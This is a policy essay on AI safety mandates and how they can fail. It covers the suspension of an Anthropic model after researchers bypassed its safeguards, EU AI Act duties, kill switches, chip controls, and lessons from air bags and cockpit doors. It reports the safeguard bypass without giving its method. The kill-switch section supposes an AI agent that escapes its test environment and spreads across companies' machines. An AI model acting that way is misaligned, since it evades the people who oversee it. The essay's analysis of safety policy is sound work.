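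In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, argued that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. She was at least partly right, since the filter Anthropic later added blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

### Two accounts of the danger

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had little commercial reason to exaggerate. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the government's side, saying that officials used export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. He described the danger as the "operability of a cyber weapon".

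Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It said the software flaws in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them. After two more weeks of work with Amazon and the government, Anthropic reported that less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had found the same flaws as Fable 5. The company had an obvious interest in this result, but Stamos also thought the findings did not justify the alarm, as did Moussouris, who had seen a copy of them.

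A simple inequality shows where the two accounts conflict. Let p be the chance that the weakness gave attackers an ability they could not get elsewhere, H the harm they would then do, and C the cost of the suspension. If the suspension would prevent that harm, it is worth ordering when

pH > C

If H is 100 times C, a chance of just over 1% is enough to justify the suspension. The government therefore did not have to show that Anthropic was probably wrong, and it kept C low by acting before customers depended on the model. But if attackers could get the same help from GPT-5.5, p is close to zero and suspending Fable 5 protects almost nobody, however serious the flaws the model finds. The best evidence for the government's case would be a comparison of Fable 5 with other models, but the government has not published one.

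Some observers suspected a political motive. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had put the company on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before the launch and approved its release. But *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. This suggests that officials were worried about more than one company, even if they treated Anthropic more harshly.

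### The terms of Fable 5's return

Anthropic added a stricter classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. That figure does not measure how well the classifier resists other techniques. The company also set up a team to monitor reports of new bypasses around the clock and invited outside researchers to submit them. It promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, so officials can test the models and their safeguards before release.

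Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for rating bypasses. The proposed criteria are how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. The first criterion addresses the question Anthropic and the government disagreed on in June. A shared answer would have given both sides something to test before the letter went out. However, the companies that sell the models should not be the only ones to write the scale.

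The government handled GPT-5.6 differently. OpenAI previewed the model for officials and, at their request, released it first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI accepted this as a short-term step, but Axios reports that the company considered such reviews unsustainable. A limited launch delays the benefits of a new model for everyone outside the group, but it does not take away a model that customers already use, and the company can check a short list of partners before giving them access.

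## Which AI safety requirements could repeat these failures?

The June order covered two models from one company and lasted less than three weeks. Standing rules, some already law and others still in draft, would apply to many companies for years, so a flaw in one could do more damage.

The evidence for these risks varies in strength. A risk is *observed* if an official requirement has already caused the same kind of failure in an AI service. It is *inferred* if a similar feature has failed that way elsewhere, and *conjectured* if the failure is plausible but has no close precedent.

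| Requirement | Status, December 2026 | Failure it could repeat | Protection in the text | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: automatic logs | Law, applies from December 2027 | Thieves take the records, or logging overloads the system | Data-protection law limits storage | Inferred |
| EU: human oversight | Law, applies from December 2027 | Reviewers accept wrong outputs or fall behind | Reviewers need training and authority | Inferred |
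| EU: robustness and security | Law, applies from December 2027 | Backups share a weakness | General duty of resilience | Inferred |
| California: state shutdown order | Recommendation | The stop reaches far beyond the danger | The company can act first | Observed |
| California: outside testing | Recommendation | Every company passes the same flawed test | The state can revoke testers' licences | Inferred |
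| US: AI Emergency Button Act | Bills in both houses | The stop comes too late | None against delay | Inferred |
| US: location checks on chips | Bill | A slow network causes a false alarm | Suspicion leads to a report, not a stop | Conjectured |
| Remote disabling of chips | Research proposal | Attackers use the switch | Depends on the design | Inferred |
| Texas: disconnecting large power users | Law, in force | The cut hits a service that others depend on | Exemptions for some critical sites | Inferred |

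### Logs, reviewers and backups under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act became law in August 2024, but most of its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Amendments agreed in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and border control, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. Under Articles 19 and 26, both the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it, must keep the logs they control for at least six months. A system that logs 10,000 decisions a day would accumulate about 1.8 million records in that time. The articles set no maximum, although EU data-protection law forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary. If thieves took the logs, they could obtain records that the provider or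 deployer had kept because the law required it.

The articles also leave open what a system should do when its logging fails. If it stops, a full disk can shut down a working service, but if it continues, investigators may lack a record of the period they most need to examine. Storing logs locally and continuing to run would be sensible for most uses, but police facial recognition is different because an unrecorded search is itself a danger.

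Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design systems so that people can disregard or reverse an output, and can press a button that stops the system "in a safe state". The safe state matters because the Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco did its worst damage after it had already stopped once. Article 26 requires the people overseeing a system to have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But neither article limits how many cases one person handles or requires anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch, so a deployer could comply with both and still end up with automation bias or a backlog.

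The Act goes further for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from street cameras. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until two people have separately confirmed it. Suppose each of them wrongly confirms a false match one time in five. If their errors were independent, both would confirm it in 4% of cases. If half of each person's errors come from something they share, such as a blurred photograph, the formula for common-cause failures gives

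(0.5 × 0.2)² + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.11

or 11%. The second reviewer still cuts the errors almost by half, but anyone who assumed independence would underestimate them nearly threefold.

Article 26 also requires deployers to suspend a system's use and inform the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. The article does not require them to have a fallback. A bank can assess loans by hand for a while, though more slowly, but a hospital that has used AI for years to sort emergency patients may no longer have the staff or the practice to sort them without it.

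Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and suggests backups as one way to achieve robustness. It does not require a backup to be independent of the main system. Two models trained on the same data may well make the same mistakes, in which case switching from one to the other would achieve little.

Reassessment rules could discourage security fixes, though this risk is more speculative. Under Article 43, a system can need a new assessment if a change affects its compliance and the provider did not plan for that change in the original assessment. A provider might therefore delay an urgent fix or choose a weaker one that avoids reassessment. Providers can reduce this risk by describing likely changes in advance.

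### How much a stop switches off

The term "kill switch" covers very different things. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes several levels at which somebody can halt an AI system. A company can restrict one customer's access to a model or block a harness, the software through which a model takes actions. A network operator can block one internet address or many. Somebody can also disconnect a single chip or an entire data centre. The person who controls the switch need not work for the company that developed the model.

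The right level depends on the incident. Blocking an account may be enough against a criminal who uses a commercial model, but an AI agent that has escaped its test environment unnoticed may be running on several companies' machines. Suppose that blocking one account causes 1 unit of disruption and works half the time, while shutting down a data centre causes 1,000 units and works nine times in ten. If the incident does harm H unless somebody stops it, the expected totals are

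narrow stop: 1 + 0.5H

broad stop: 1,000 + 0.1H

The broad stop is better only if H exceeds about 2,500. An operator with enough time can try the narrow stop first, which in this example halves the expected disruption. That works only if the operator can tell whether the narrow stop succeeded, which may be hard with an escaped agent.

The suspension of Fable 5 was a broad stop because it switched off the whole model to exclude some users. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* criticises the government for not having published criteria or timelines for its wider process of reviewing new models.

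In an earlier and milder case, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI in March 2023 to stop processing Italian users' data. To comply, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that during this time Italians made more use of tools that disguise a user's location, so the block disrupted access without fully preventing it.

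Several American bills would make companies build a kill switch. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require one in advanced models sold in the United States. *Senate BLOCKS AI ‘kill switch’ bill* (Mark, 2026) reports that Kennedy tried to speed the bill through the Senate by unanimous consent in September but failed. A single objection can defeat such a request, so the failure is weak evidence of how much support the bill has. Representative Thomas Kean Jr. introduced a House bill with the same name on 24 September (Targeted News Service). Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

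Kennedy has explained that the developer, not the government, would decide when to press the button. This guards against a hasty official order, but it leaves the decision with a company that would pay for the stop and may not pay for the harm. Suppose stopping would cost a developer $10 million and prevent $80 million of harm, of which the developer would bear $8 million. Stopping would leave the developer $2 million worse off, so it has a financial reason to wait. Even Knight Capital, which bore nearly all of its own losses in 2012, was slow to stop its router.

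The Lieu–Moran bill would instead let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

### California's proposed shutdown power

In 2024, California came close to requiring a shutdown switch for the largest AI models. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down promptly, and to have that ability in place before training began. The requirement covered only models and copies under the developer's control. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, a failure that the switch itself could cause.

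The governor revived the idea two years after his veto (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, signed on 18 September 2026, asked officials to study a kill switch whose effectiveness an independent organisation would verify "on an ongoing basis". They also had to consider placing such organisations inside AI companies' laboratories.

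*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the resulting recommendations, which came out on 18 November. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, and independent organisations would test models throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified protocols for shutting their models down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

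None of this is law. State legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly after taking office. But a bipartisan House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as outside audits and incident reports, according to Broadband Breakfast. One of its sponsors has since outlined a version that would let stricter state laws stand, but no text has followed.

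The shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters report carried by Lost Coast Outpost. This limit is useful because the company, which knows its own system best, could try a narrow stop first. But a company may refuse because it thinks the danger is small, as Anthropic did in June, and the state would then need a way to decide who is right.

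*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the US research institute RAND, finds no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Frazier (2026) objects in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have not settled who may use a kill switch, what it turns off or when its use is justified. It is also unclear where a state's shutdown order should apply. If it covered a model everywhere, one state's officials could switch off a service for customers around the world, but limiting it to Californians would require the company to sort users by location, which is unreliable.

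Testing the switch completely requires shutting the service down. A ten-minute test every month would take it offline for two hours a year. Testing on a small copy avoids this but can miss faults that appear only at full scale, as OpenAI's engineers discovered with their telemetry in 2024. A company could instead shut down one part of the live service at a time while the rest took over its traffic, which would at least test real equipment.

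Outside testing could also create a shared weakness. If five companies rely on one testing organisation, and its tests miss a particular danger, all five will pass. A statewide standard can have the same effect on a larger scale. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the regulator's dilemma: acting too early can entrench rules that do not work, while waiting leaves the public exposed. California's existing law, SB 53, addresses this dilemma by letting companies design their own safety practices and publish them. This produces weaker practices at some companies, but makes it less likely that all of them will repeat the same mistake.

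Testers also need access, and an organisation with staff inside several laboratories would be a valuable target for spies, since a single breach could expose several companies' secrets. The recommendations would have the state license these organisations and revoke the licences of those that lack independence or expertise. Independence is a real concern. Rif Saurous of the testing nonprofit METR told a state hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, according to Lost Coast Outpost. Having the state assign auditors, as the panel suggests, would relieve that pressure but would not reduce the risk of a breach.

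Two other recommendations carry risks that are only conjectured. The first would require companies to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, so engineers might be writing the report while still containing the incident. Requiring only a short first notice, with details to follow, as EU cybersecurity law already does, would largely avoid this. Under the second, the state could cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI. Depending on how lawmakers define it, the cap might also restrict AI that finds flaws in other models.

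### Switches and location checks in chips

Some proposals would build controls into the hardware. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require advanced AI chips to have a location-verification mechanism before export, mainly to catch smugglers who take them to China. Exporters would have to report chips that turned up somewhere other than their intended destination.

One method is to send a chip a signal and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that takes t milliseconds proves that

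distance ≤ 150 × t kilometres

A reply after 10 milliseconds places the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server that contacted it. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. Network congestion also delays replies, so a late reply can be a false alarm. This does little harm if a late reply leads only to an inquiry, but if it disabled the chip, any network fault could cause a spurious stop.

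Nvidia, which makes most of these chips, opposes any built-in means of disabling them. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a kill switch in a chip is a permanent flaw that attackers will eventually find. He compared it with the Clipper chip of the 1990s, an encryption device that gave the US government a way to decrypt messages. The comparison only partly fits, because the method that the researcher Matt Blaze discovered in 1994 let users evade the government's access but did not let outsiders read anybody's messages. Nvidia also had a commercial motive, since Chinese regulators had just questioned the company about possible backdoors in chips it sold in China.

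A closer precedent supports Reber. On 24 February 2022, attackers broke into the network through which Viasat managed its satellite internet service and sent commands that disabled tens of thousands of modems in Europe. Operators lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, though the turbines kept generating. Viasat managed the modems remotely for its own reasons, so this was a "voluntary counterpart".

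Researchers who favour controls in chips reply that manufacturers already decide which firmware a chip will accept, and that good cryptography can keep a new function equally safe. In 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND described a design in which a chip needs a digitally signed licence that expires. The chip stops unless somebody renews the licence, so nobody has to reach it to shut it down. An attacker who broke into the licensing server could withhold renewals but not switch off every chip at once.

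This design replaces one weakness with another, because the chips now depend on the server. Suppose licences last 30 days, expiry dates are evenly spread, and each chip renews on its last day. A two-day server outage would stop about 7% of the chips. If all the licences expired on the same date, the outage could stop every chip, much as Germany's solar inverters would all have disconnected at 50.2 hertz. Renewing 15 days early would let every chip survive an outage of up to 15 days, but a chip would also keep working for at least 15 days after the authorities refused to renew its licence. Expiring licences are too slow to help in an emergency that unfolds within hours.

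Expiry dates have already caused a large outage. In December 2018, an expired certificate in Ericsson's software cut off mobile data on the British network O2, which served about 32 million people. Here too, nobody had required the company to build its software that way.

### Cutting the power

Other proposals would act on whole sites. One in the United Kingdom would give the government power over AI computing as a last resort, after officials have tried narrower measures. That condition is important because any such power could stop unrelated work in the same building.

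Texas already has a law for cutting power to data centres, though its purpose is to protect the electricity grid. Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, applies to customers that draw at least 75 megawatts, as many AI data centres do. Those that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets their utility cut their power when a shortage forces blackouts. The grid operator can also tell large customers with backup generators to use them or reduce their demand.

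The law was a response to the winter storm of February 2021, when the grid operator ordered blackouts that left millions of Texans without heat. The state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. The blackouts created a new failure mode because some utilities cut power to gas facilities that supplied power stations, which made the shortage worse. The utilities were complying with the operator's order to reduce load, but they chose which lines to cut.

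Senate Bill 6 exempts critical gas facilities and industrial customers for whom an outage would endanger life on their own premises, but a data centre's most vulnerable users are usually elsewhere. If a hospital in Dallas relied on an AI service that ran in a single Texas data centre, the exemption would not protect the hospital.

Cutting off many data centres at once can also unbalance the grid. In July 2024 a power line fault in northern Virginia caused data centres to switch to their own backup power almost simultaneously, which cut demand by about 1,500 megawatts. The grid suddenly had too much power, and operators had to reduce generation. The data centres' owners had chosen the protective settings themselves rather than being required to use them. A Texas utility that plans a disconnection can do it in stages, which isn't possible when a fault triggers it.

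Most large data centres have backup generators, so their services can continue without grid power. Disconnecting a data centre from the grid would therefore be a poor way to stop a dangerous AI system, which could keep running until the generators ran out of fuel or somebody turned them off.

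## Do such mandates still prevent more harm than they cause?

A collection of accidents can show how a safeguard fails but not how often, because it leaves out the accidents that the safeguard prevented. Investigators can examine a car in which an air bag killed somebody, but a driver saved by an air bag may never know it, and nobody reports a crash that a safeguard prevented. The best-known cases, such as the Germanwings crash, are also among the most unusual, so they are a poor guide to what a safeguard usually does.

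Researchers who want to count both sides have to estimate what would have happened without the safeguard. For cars, they can start from the deaths that did occur. If a device prevents a fraction e of the deaths among people who have it, and n of those people died anyway, then

lives saved = n × e / (1 − e)

Suppose a safety device prevents 20% of the deaths that would occur without it, and 80 people with the device died. Without it, 100 would have died, so it saved 20. If it really prevents only 10%, it saved about 9. Researchers can estimate this percentage by comparing death rates in similar cars with and without the device. Kahane, in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, reports that by 2014 NHTSA had evaluated virtually every life-saving technology introduced in US cars between about 1960 and 2010. The totals of lives saved are still estimates. Jensen, writing for the news organisation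 FairWarning, quotes the agency's warning that "no database" could supply everything needed for an exact count.

### Air bags that saved adults and killed children

Frontal air bags are a good test because NHTSA has figures for both the deaths they caused and the lives they saved. Its *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2009) lists 296 deaths that investigators had confirmed air bags caused, and estimates that air bags had saved 28,244 people, or about 95 for each person killed. The estimate of lives saved comes from a statistical model, but it would have to be nearly 100 times too high for air bags to have killed more people than they saved.

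The total does not show who benefited and who was harmed. Of the 296 dead, 191 were children. Kahane's *An Evaluation of the 1998-1999 Redesign of Frontal Air Bags* describes the people saved by first-generation air bags as drivers and adult or teenage passengers. The people harmed were close to the bag when it inflated. Passenger air bags killed 29 infants in rear-facing seats, which hold a baby's head next to the bag. They also killed 138 children who wore no belt or wore it wrongly. In 115 of those cases, the driver had braked before the crash, which throws an unbelted child towards the bag.

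Air bags killed children partly because a federal crash test required manufacturers to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man at up to 30 mph, so they built bags that inflated with great force. NHTSA relaxed the test in 1997, and manufacturers made later bags less powerful. Passenger air bags in cars from model year 1995 killed 0.539 children per million vehicle-years, compared with 0.065 in cars from 1998. Safety campaigns also persuaded parents to put children in the back seat, so the redesign does not account for the whole decline. The less powerful bags do not appear to protect adults any less, according to *Front Air Bag Nondeployments in Frontal Crashes*. NHTSA now estimates that frontal air bags have saved more than 50,000 lives over 30 years.

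Nearly nine in ten of the children killed by passenger air bags were in cars from model year 1997 or earlier. Federal law required those cars to have automatic protection, but manufacturers could still use automatic seat belts instead of air bags, so these deaths are best graded "driven by compliance".

In *Validating Benefit and Cost Estimates*, Thompson, Segui-Gomez and Graham (2002) checked the government's 1984 predictions for the air bag rule against data from 1997. The predictions had overstated how well air bags work and how many people would die without them, and had understated how many people would wear seat belts. All three errors made the rule look better than it was. Underestimating seat belt use had this effect because an air bag adds less protection for someone already wearing a belt. NHTSA estimated in 2009 that about 60% of the drivers saved by air bags were unbelted, although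 most Americans wore belts by then.

Thompson and her colleagues still judged air bags a reasonable investment. None of the three main errors they identified concerns the children's deaths, probably because 191 deaths barely change a total in the tens of thousands. A regulator who checks only the total can miss a serious harm to one group.

### Half a century of car safety standards

Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars*, added up the costs and benefits of all US car safety standards from 1968 to 2019. For costs, they used studies that priced the added parts, and included the extra fuel that heavier cars burn. For benefits, they valued the deaths, injuries, damage and loss of quality of life avoided. They also separated technology that the standards brought about from technology that manufacturers installed voluntarily.

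| 1968–2019, in 2019 dollars | Cost | Benefit | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributable to the standards | $586 billion | $10.9 trillion | about $19 |
| Installed voluntarily | $464 billion | $6.4 trillion | about $14 |
| Total | $1.05 trillion | $17.3 trillion | about $16 |

The standards still return almost $4 for each dollar spent when the calculation leaves out quality of life and counts only losses such as medical bills, lost work and damaged property. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* estimates that they prevented more than 860,000 deaths, including about 40,000 in 2019. For comparison, an estimated 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026).

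NHTSA was evaluating its own rules, and the split between required and voluntary technology depends on assumptions about what manufacturers would have done without them. Campaigns and state laws that persuaded people to wear belts also produced some of the benefit, and the analysis does not count the cost of those campaigns. Correcting these weaknesses would probably not eliminate a nineteenfold return.

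Safety rules can do more good than harm on average, but any new rule may still do more harm than good. In an older review of US regulation, Hahn and Hird found that the net benefit of social regulation, which includes safety rules, was positive but small. They also found that estimates for particular policies varied enormously, especially in transport.

### What the cockpit door has to prevent

Car crashes are common enough to support statistics. Hijackings are not, so Stewart and Mueller, in *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures* (2008), had to rely on assumptions. They supposed that without new security measures the United States would suffer an attack like that of 11 September 2001 once every ten years, or about 300 deaths a year. They credited better security before boarding with preventing half of this risk. They then divided the other half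 equally among reinforced doors, resistance by crew and passengers, and air marshals, which gave each about 16.67%. The doors cost about $40 million a year, so

cost per life saved = $40 million / (0.1667 × 300) ≈ $800,000

US agencies typically accept a cost of $1 million to $10 million per life saved. The figure for air marshals was far higher, $180 million, because they cost $900 million a year and Stewart and Mueller assumed they would be on only a tenth of the flights that hijackers chose.

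The formula leaves out deaths that the doors cause, but these are simple to include. The Germanwings crash killed 150 people, and the 2013 LAM Mozambique crash, in which the captain locked out his co-pilot, killed 33. Together, they average about 8 deaths a year since April 2003, the US deadline for installing the doors. Subtracting these from the 50 lives that the doors supposedly save each year leaves 42, at a cost of about $950,000 each.

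This adjustment is biased against the doors because it compares deaths worldwide with lives saved in the United States alone, and it assumes that everyone on both flights would have survived with an ordinary door. Even so, the doors would save more people than they kill if attacks on the scale of 2001 were attempted more than about once every 60 years.

Nobody knows whether attacks would be that frequent. Stewart and Mueller note that hijackings had killed nobody inside the United States in the years before 2001, so an estimate near zero is also possible. On that estimate, the door causes more deaths than it prevents. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, reports that they later acknowledged their method was incomplete because it left out economic losses. They now calculate how likely an attack must be for a measure to be worth its cost, which at least makes the disputed number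 explicit. The door probably passes this test, but with much less certainty than the air bag.

### Collisions that never happened

Nobody can count the mid-air collisions that collision-avoidance systems have prevented, because a crew that follows the advice never learns whether the aircraft would have hit. Engineers instead simulate large numbers of close encounters, with and without the system, and calculate

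risk ratio = collisions with the system / collisions without it

The numerator includes collisions that the system itself causes, so the ratio reflects both the harm it prevents and the harm it causes. ICAO's design standard limits the ratio to 0.18 when the other aircraft has no such system, 0.04 when both aircraft have one and both crews obey it, and 0.32 when the other aircraft has one but its crew does not respond.

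Out of 100 encounters that would otherwise end in a collision, a system that just meets the standard would still allow 4 collisions if both crews obey it and 32 if one does not. Überlingen was worse than the second case because one crew did the opposite of what its system advised. These figures support ICAO's decision to keep the equipment and tell pilots to obey it. But the simulated figures depend on assumptions about how pilots behave, and designers find it hard to predict behaviour like the confusion over Überlingen.

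### Drivers who feel safer

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had cancelled out the benefit of US car safety standards by taking more risks. He used data from before the standards to predict the death rate without them, and found that the actual rate was about the same. He concluded that fewer occupants died in each crash, but that there were more crashes and more pedestrians died. Critics objected that his results changed with small changes to the model and that his data included vehicles the standards did not cover.

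For drivers to cancel out a safety device completely, their behaviour has to change a great deal. Suppose that car occupants account for 80% of road deaths and pedestrians for 20%, and that a device cuts occupants' risk of death in a crash by 40%. If crashes of every kind then increase by a fraction x, total deaths change by a factor of

(0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2) × (1 + x) = 0.68 × (1 + x)

Drivers would have to cause 47% more crashes to bring deaths back to the old level. If they caused 10% more, total deaths would still fall by about 25%, but 10% more pedestrians would die. A rule can therefore be worthwhile overall even if drivers offset part of its benefit, but it can also shift some of the danger to people outside the car.

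In 2003, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav tested whether seat belts make drivers careless, using data on belt use across the United States. If so, more pedestrians and cyclists should have died as belt use rose. They found no significant evidence of this, and found that belts reduced deaths overall. However, the reduction was much smaller than NHTSA had assumed, which is a reason for some caution about the agency's other totals, including the 404,000 lives that NHTSA's *Traffic Crashes Cost America $340 Billion in 2019* credits to seat belts since 1975.

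Risk compensation does happen with some devices. In a Munich experiment, some taxis had antilock brakes. Their drivers braked harder than their colleagues and had about as many accidents. Drivers feel better brakes every day but notice a seat belt's protection only in a crash, which may explain why they compensate more for brakes.

### Countervailing risks and stock objections

In *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), John Graham and Jonathan Wiener argued that regulators should count the risks a rule creates, which they called "countervailing risks", as well as the one it reduces. They also asked who bears the new risks. The first air bags, for instance, moved some of the risk of death from adults to children. Graham and Wiener urged regulators to look for options that reduce both kinds of risk, as less powerful air bags did.

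The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991) that opponents of reform have used the same few arguments since the French Revolution. One, which he called the perversity thesis, is that a reform will produce the opposite of its intended effect. Another, the futility thesis, is that it will change nothing, and Peltzman's claim about cars comes close to this. Hirschman accepted that reforms have unwanted effects, but he objected to the assumption that these usually cancel out the benefit.

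The evidence on transport safety supports both positions. Air bags killed nearly 200 children, and NHTSA could reduce such deaths only because it counted them. But the agency's figures also show that abolishing air bags because of those deaths would have been a bad mistake. Graham's later career weakens the suspicion that counting a rule's harms as well as its benefits is a tactic for blocking rules. In *Saving Lives Through Administrative Law and Economics*, he draws on his years in the White House from 2001 to 2006 to argue that cost-benefit analysis also helped to protect and advance life-saving rules.

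Regulators have usually repaired mandates that failed instead of repealing them. They kept the mandates for air bags, cockpit doors and collision-avoidance systems, and the SEC kept its market access rule after Knight Capital's losses. China's circuit breaker is an exception, because regulators suspended it after four days of trading. But a rule's survival is only weak evidence that it does more good than harm, since a poor rule can last for years if nobody has enough reason to repeal it.

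### Steamboats, red flags and SB 1047

A flawed safety mandate can take decades to fix. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 note in the *Washington University Law Review*, compares California's vetoed AI bill SB 1047 with safety laws of the industrial era. After boiler explosions on steamboats, the US Congress required inspections in 1838 but did not define what counted as safe. In 1852 a steamboat with about 500 passengers and two lifeboats burned on the Hudson, and Congress then added boiler tests and licences for pilots and engineers. Local officials still enforced the rules unevenly. In 1865 the overloaded *Sultana*, whose boiler had been poorly repaired, exploded and killed more than 1,700 people. Congress created a national inspection service in 1871.

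The steamboat laws worked badly at first but did not create a new kind of failure. According to the note, SB 1047 had similar gaps. The bill covered only models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Officials could have adjusted the computing threshold from 2027 but could not have lowered the cost threshold. Under one projection cited in the note, the cost of training such a model would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029, so the bill would have stopped covering equally powerful models as they became cheaper.

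Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865 did cause harm, mainly by delaying a useful technology rather than by creating a new failure mode. It limited self-propelled vehicles to 4 mph, or 2 mph in towns, and required somebody to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament had in mind steam engines of up to 14 tons, but the law also applied to the much lighter cars that came later.

The note concludes that regulation of new technology succeeds only with technical expertise, central oversight and a way to adapt. A handful of examples is too few to show that all three are necessary. The note also judges the steamboat laws largely by famous disasters, without comparing deaths per passenger before and after each act, so it has the same selection problem as any collection of accidents. It does concede that the 1838 law may have achieved its modest aim of making passengers safer than before.

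### A model in which a weak rule lowers safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to show how an AI rule could reduce safety even if everybody obeys it. In their model, a developer company builds a general-purpose AI system and chooses its safety level. A specialist company then adapts the system for a particular use and can make it safer. The two companies share the revenue, which rises with the final level of safety. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds, so large improvements are disproportionately expensive.

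In the simplest version, the developer brings safety to level b at a cost of b², and the specialist raises it to s at a cost of (s − b)². Revenue equals s. If they split it equally,

developer's profit = s/2 − b²

specialist's profit = s/2 − (s − b)²

The developer moves first and knows how the specialist will respond. The equations then give these results.

| Minimum safety level required | Developer's level (b) | Final level (s) | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
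|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist: 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist: 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Developer: 0.50; specialist: 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With no rule, the developer and the specialist each contribute half of the product's safety level of 0.50. If the specialist must meet a minimum of 0.49, the developer can contribute nothing, because the specialist will provide all the safety rather than leave the market. The developer saves money, the specialist loses almost all its profit, and the product ends up slightly less safe. A lower minimum can do more damage. At 0.38, the developer still gains by contributing nothing, and the safety level falls by about a quarter. Below 0.375, the rule has no effect.

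A minimum at or above the level the companies would reach anyway cannot backfire in this way. Rules on both companies can do better still. In the last row, safety doubles and both companies earn more because each can rely on the other to do its share. Without the rule, the specialist would profit by doing less than it had promised. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule on the specialist backfires whenever both companies receive part of the revenue. They found the same effect in simulations that added performance as a second quality.

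The model reduces safety to one number, assumes that customers pay more for safer products and that companies always comply, and leaves out competition and accidents. Laufer and colleagues do not test it on any real market, so the risk the model describes is *conjectured*. That risk also comes from incentives rather than from a part or procedure that breaks. The model supports setting any minimum no lower than current practice and placing duties on both the developer and the company that adapts the system. Setting such a minimum requires a measure of how safe current systems are, and no regulator yet has one for AI comparable to deaths per million vehicle-years.

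## How can a requirement be tested before it becomes law?

NHTSA learned how many children air bags were killing by counting deaths. A regulator can look for such flaws in a requirement earlier, through paper analysis, simulation or a limited trial. Paper analysis costs the least and can begin while the requirement is still a draft.

### Starting from parts or from commands

The older kind of paper analysis, failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), begins with a list of a system's parts. For each part, engineers write down how it could fail and what would follow. Many then score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, multiply the three scores, and deal with the highest results first. For example, a broken wire that scores 9, 2 and 3 gets 54. The work grows with the number of parts, so a simple device may take days and an aircraft system months.

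Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is good at finding hardware faults. For the reinforced cockpit door, it would have listed a lock that jams shut, as one did on an Air India flight in 2013. It would probably have missed the danger on the Germanwings flight, because the door worked and the pilot inside refused to open it.

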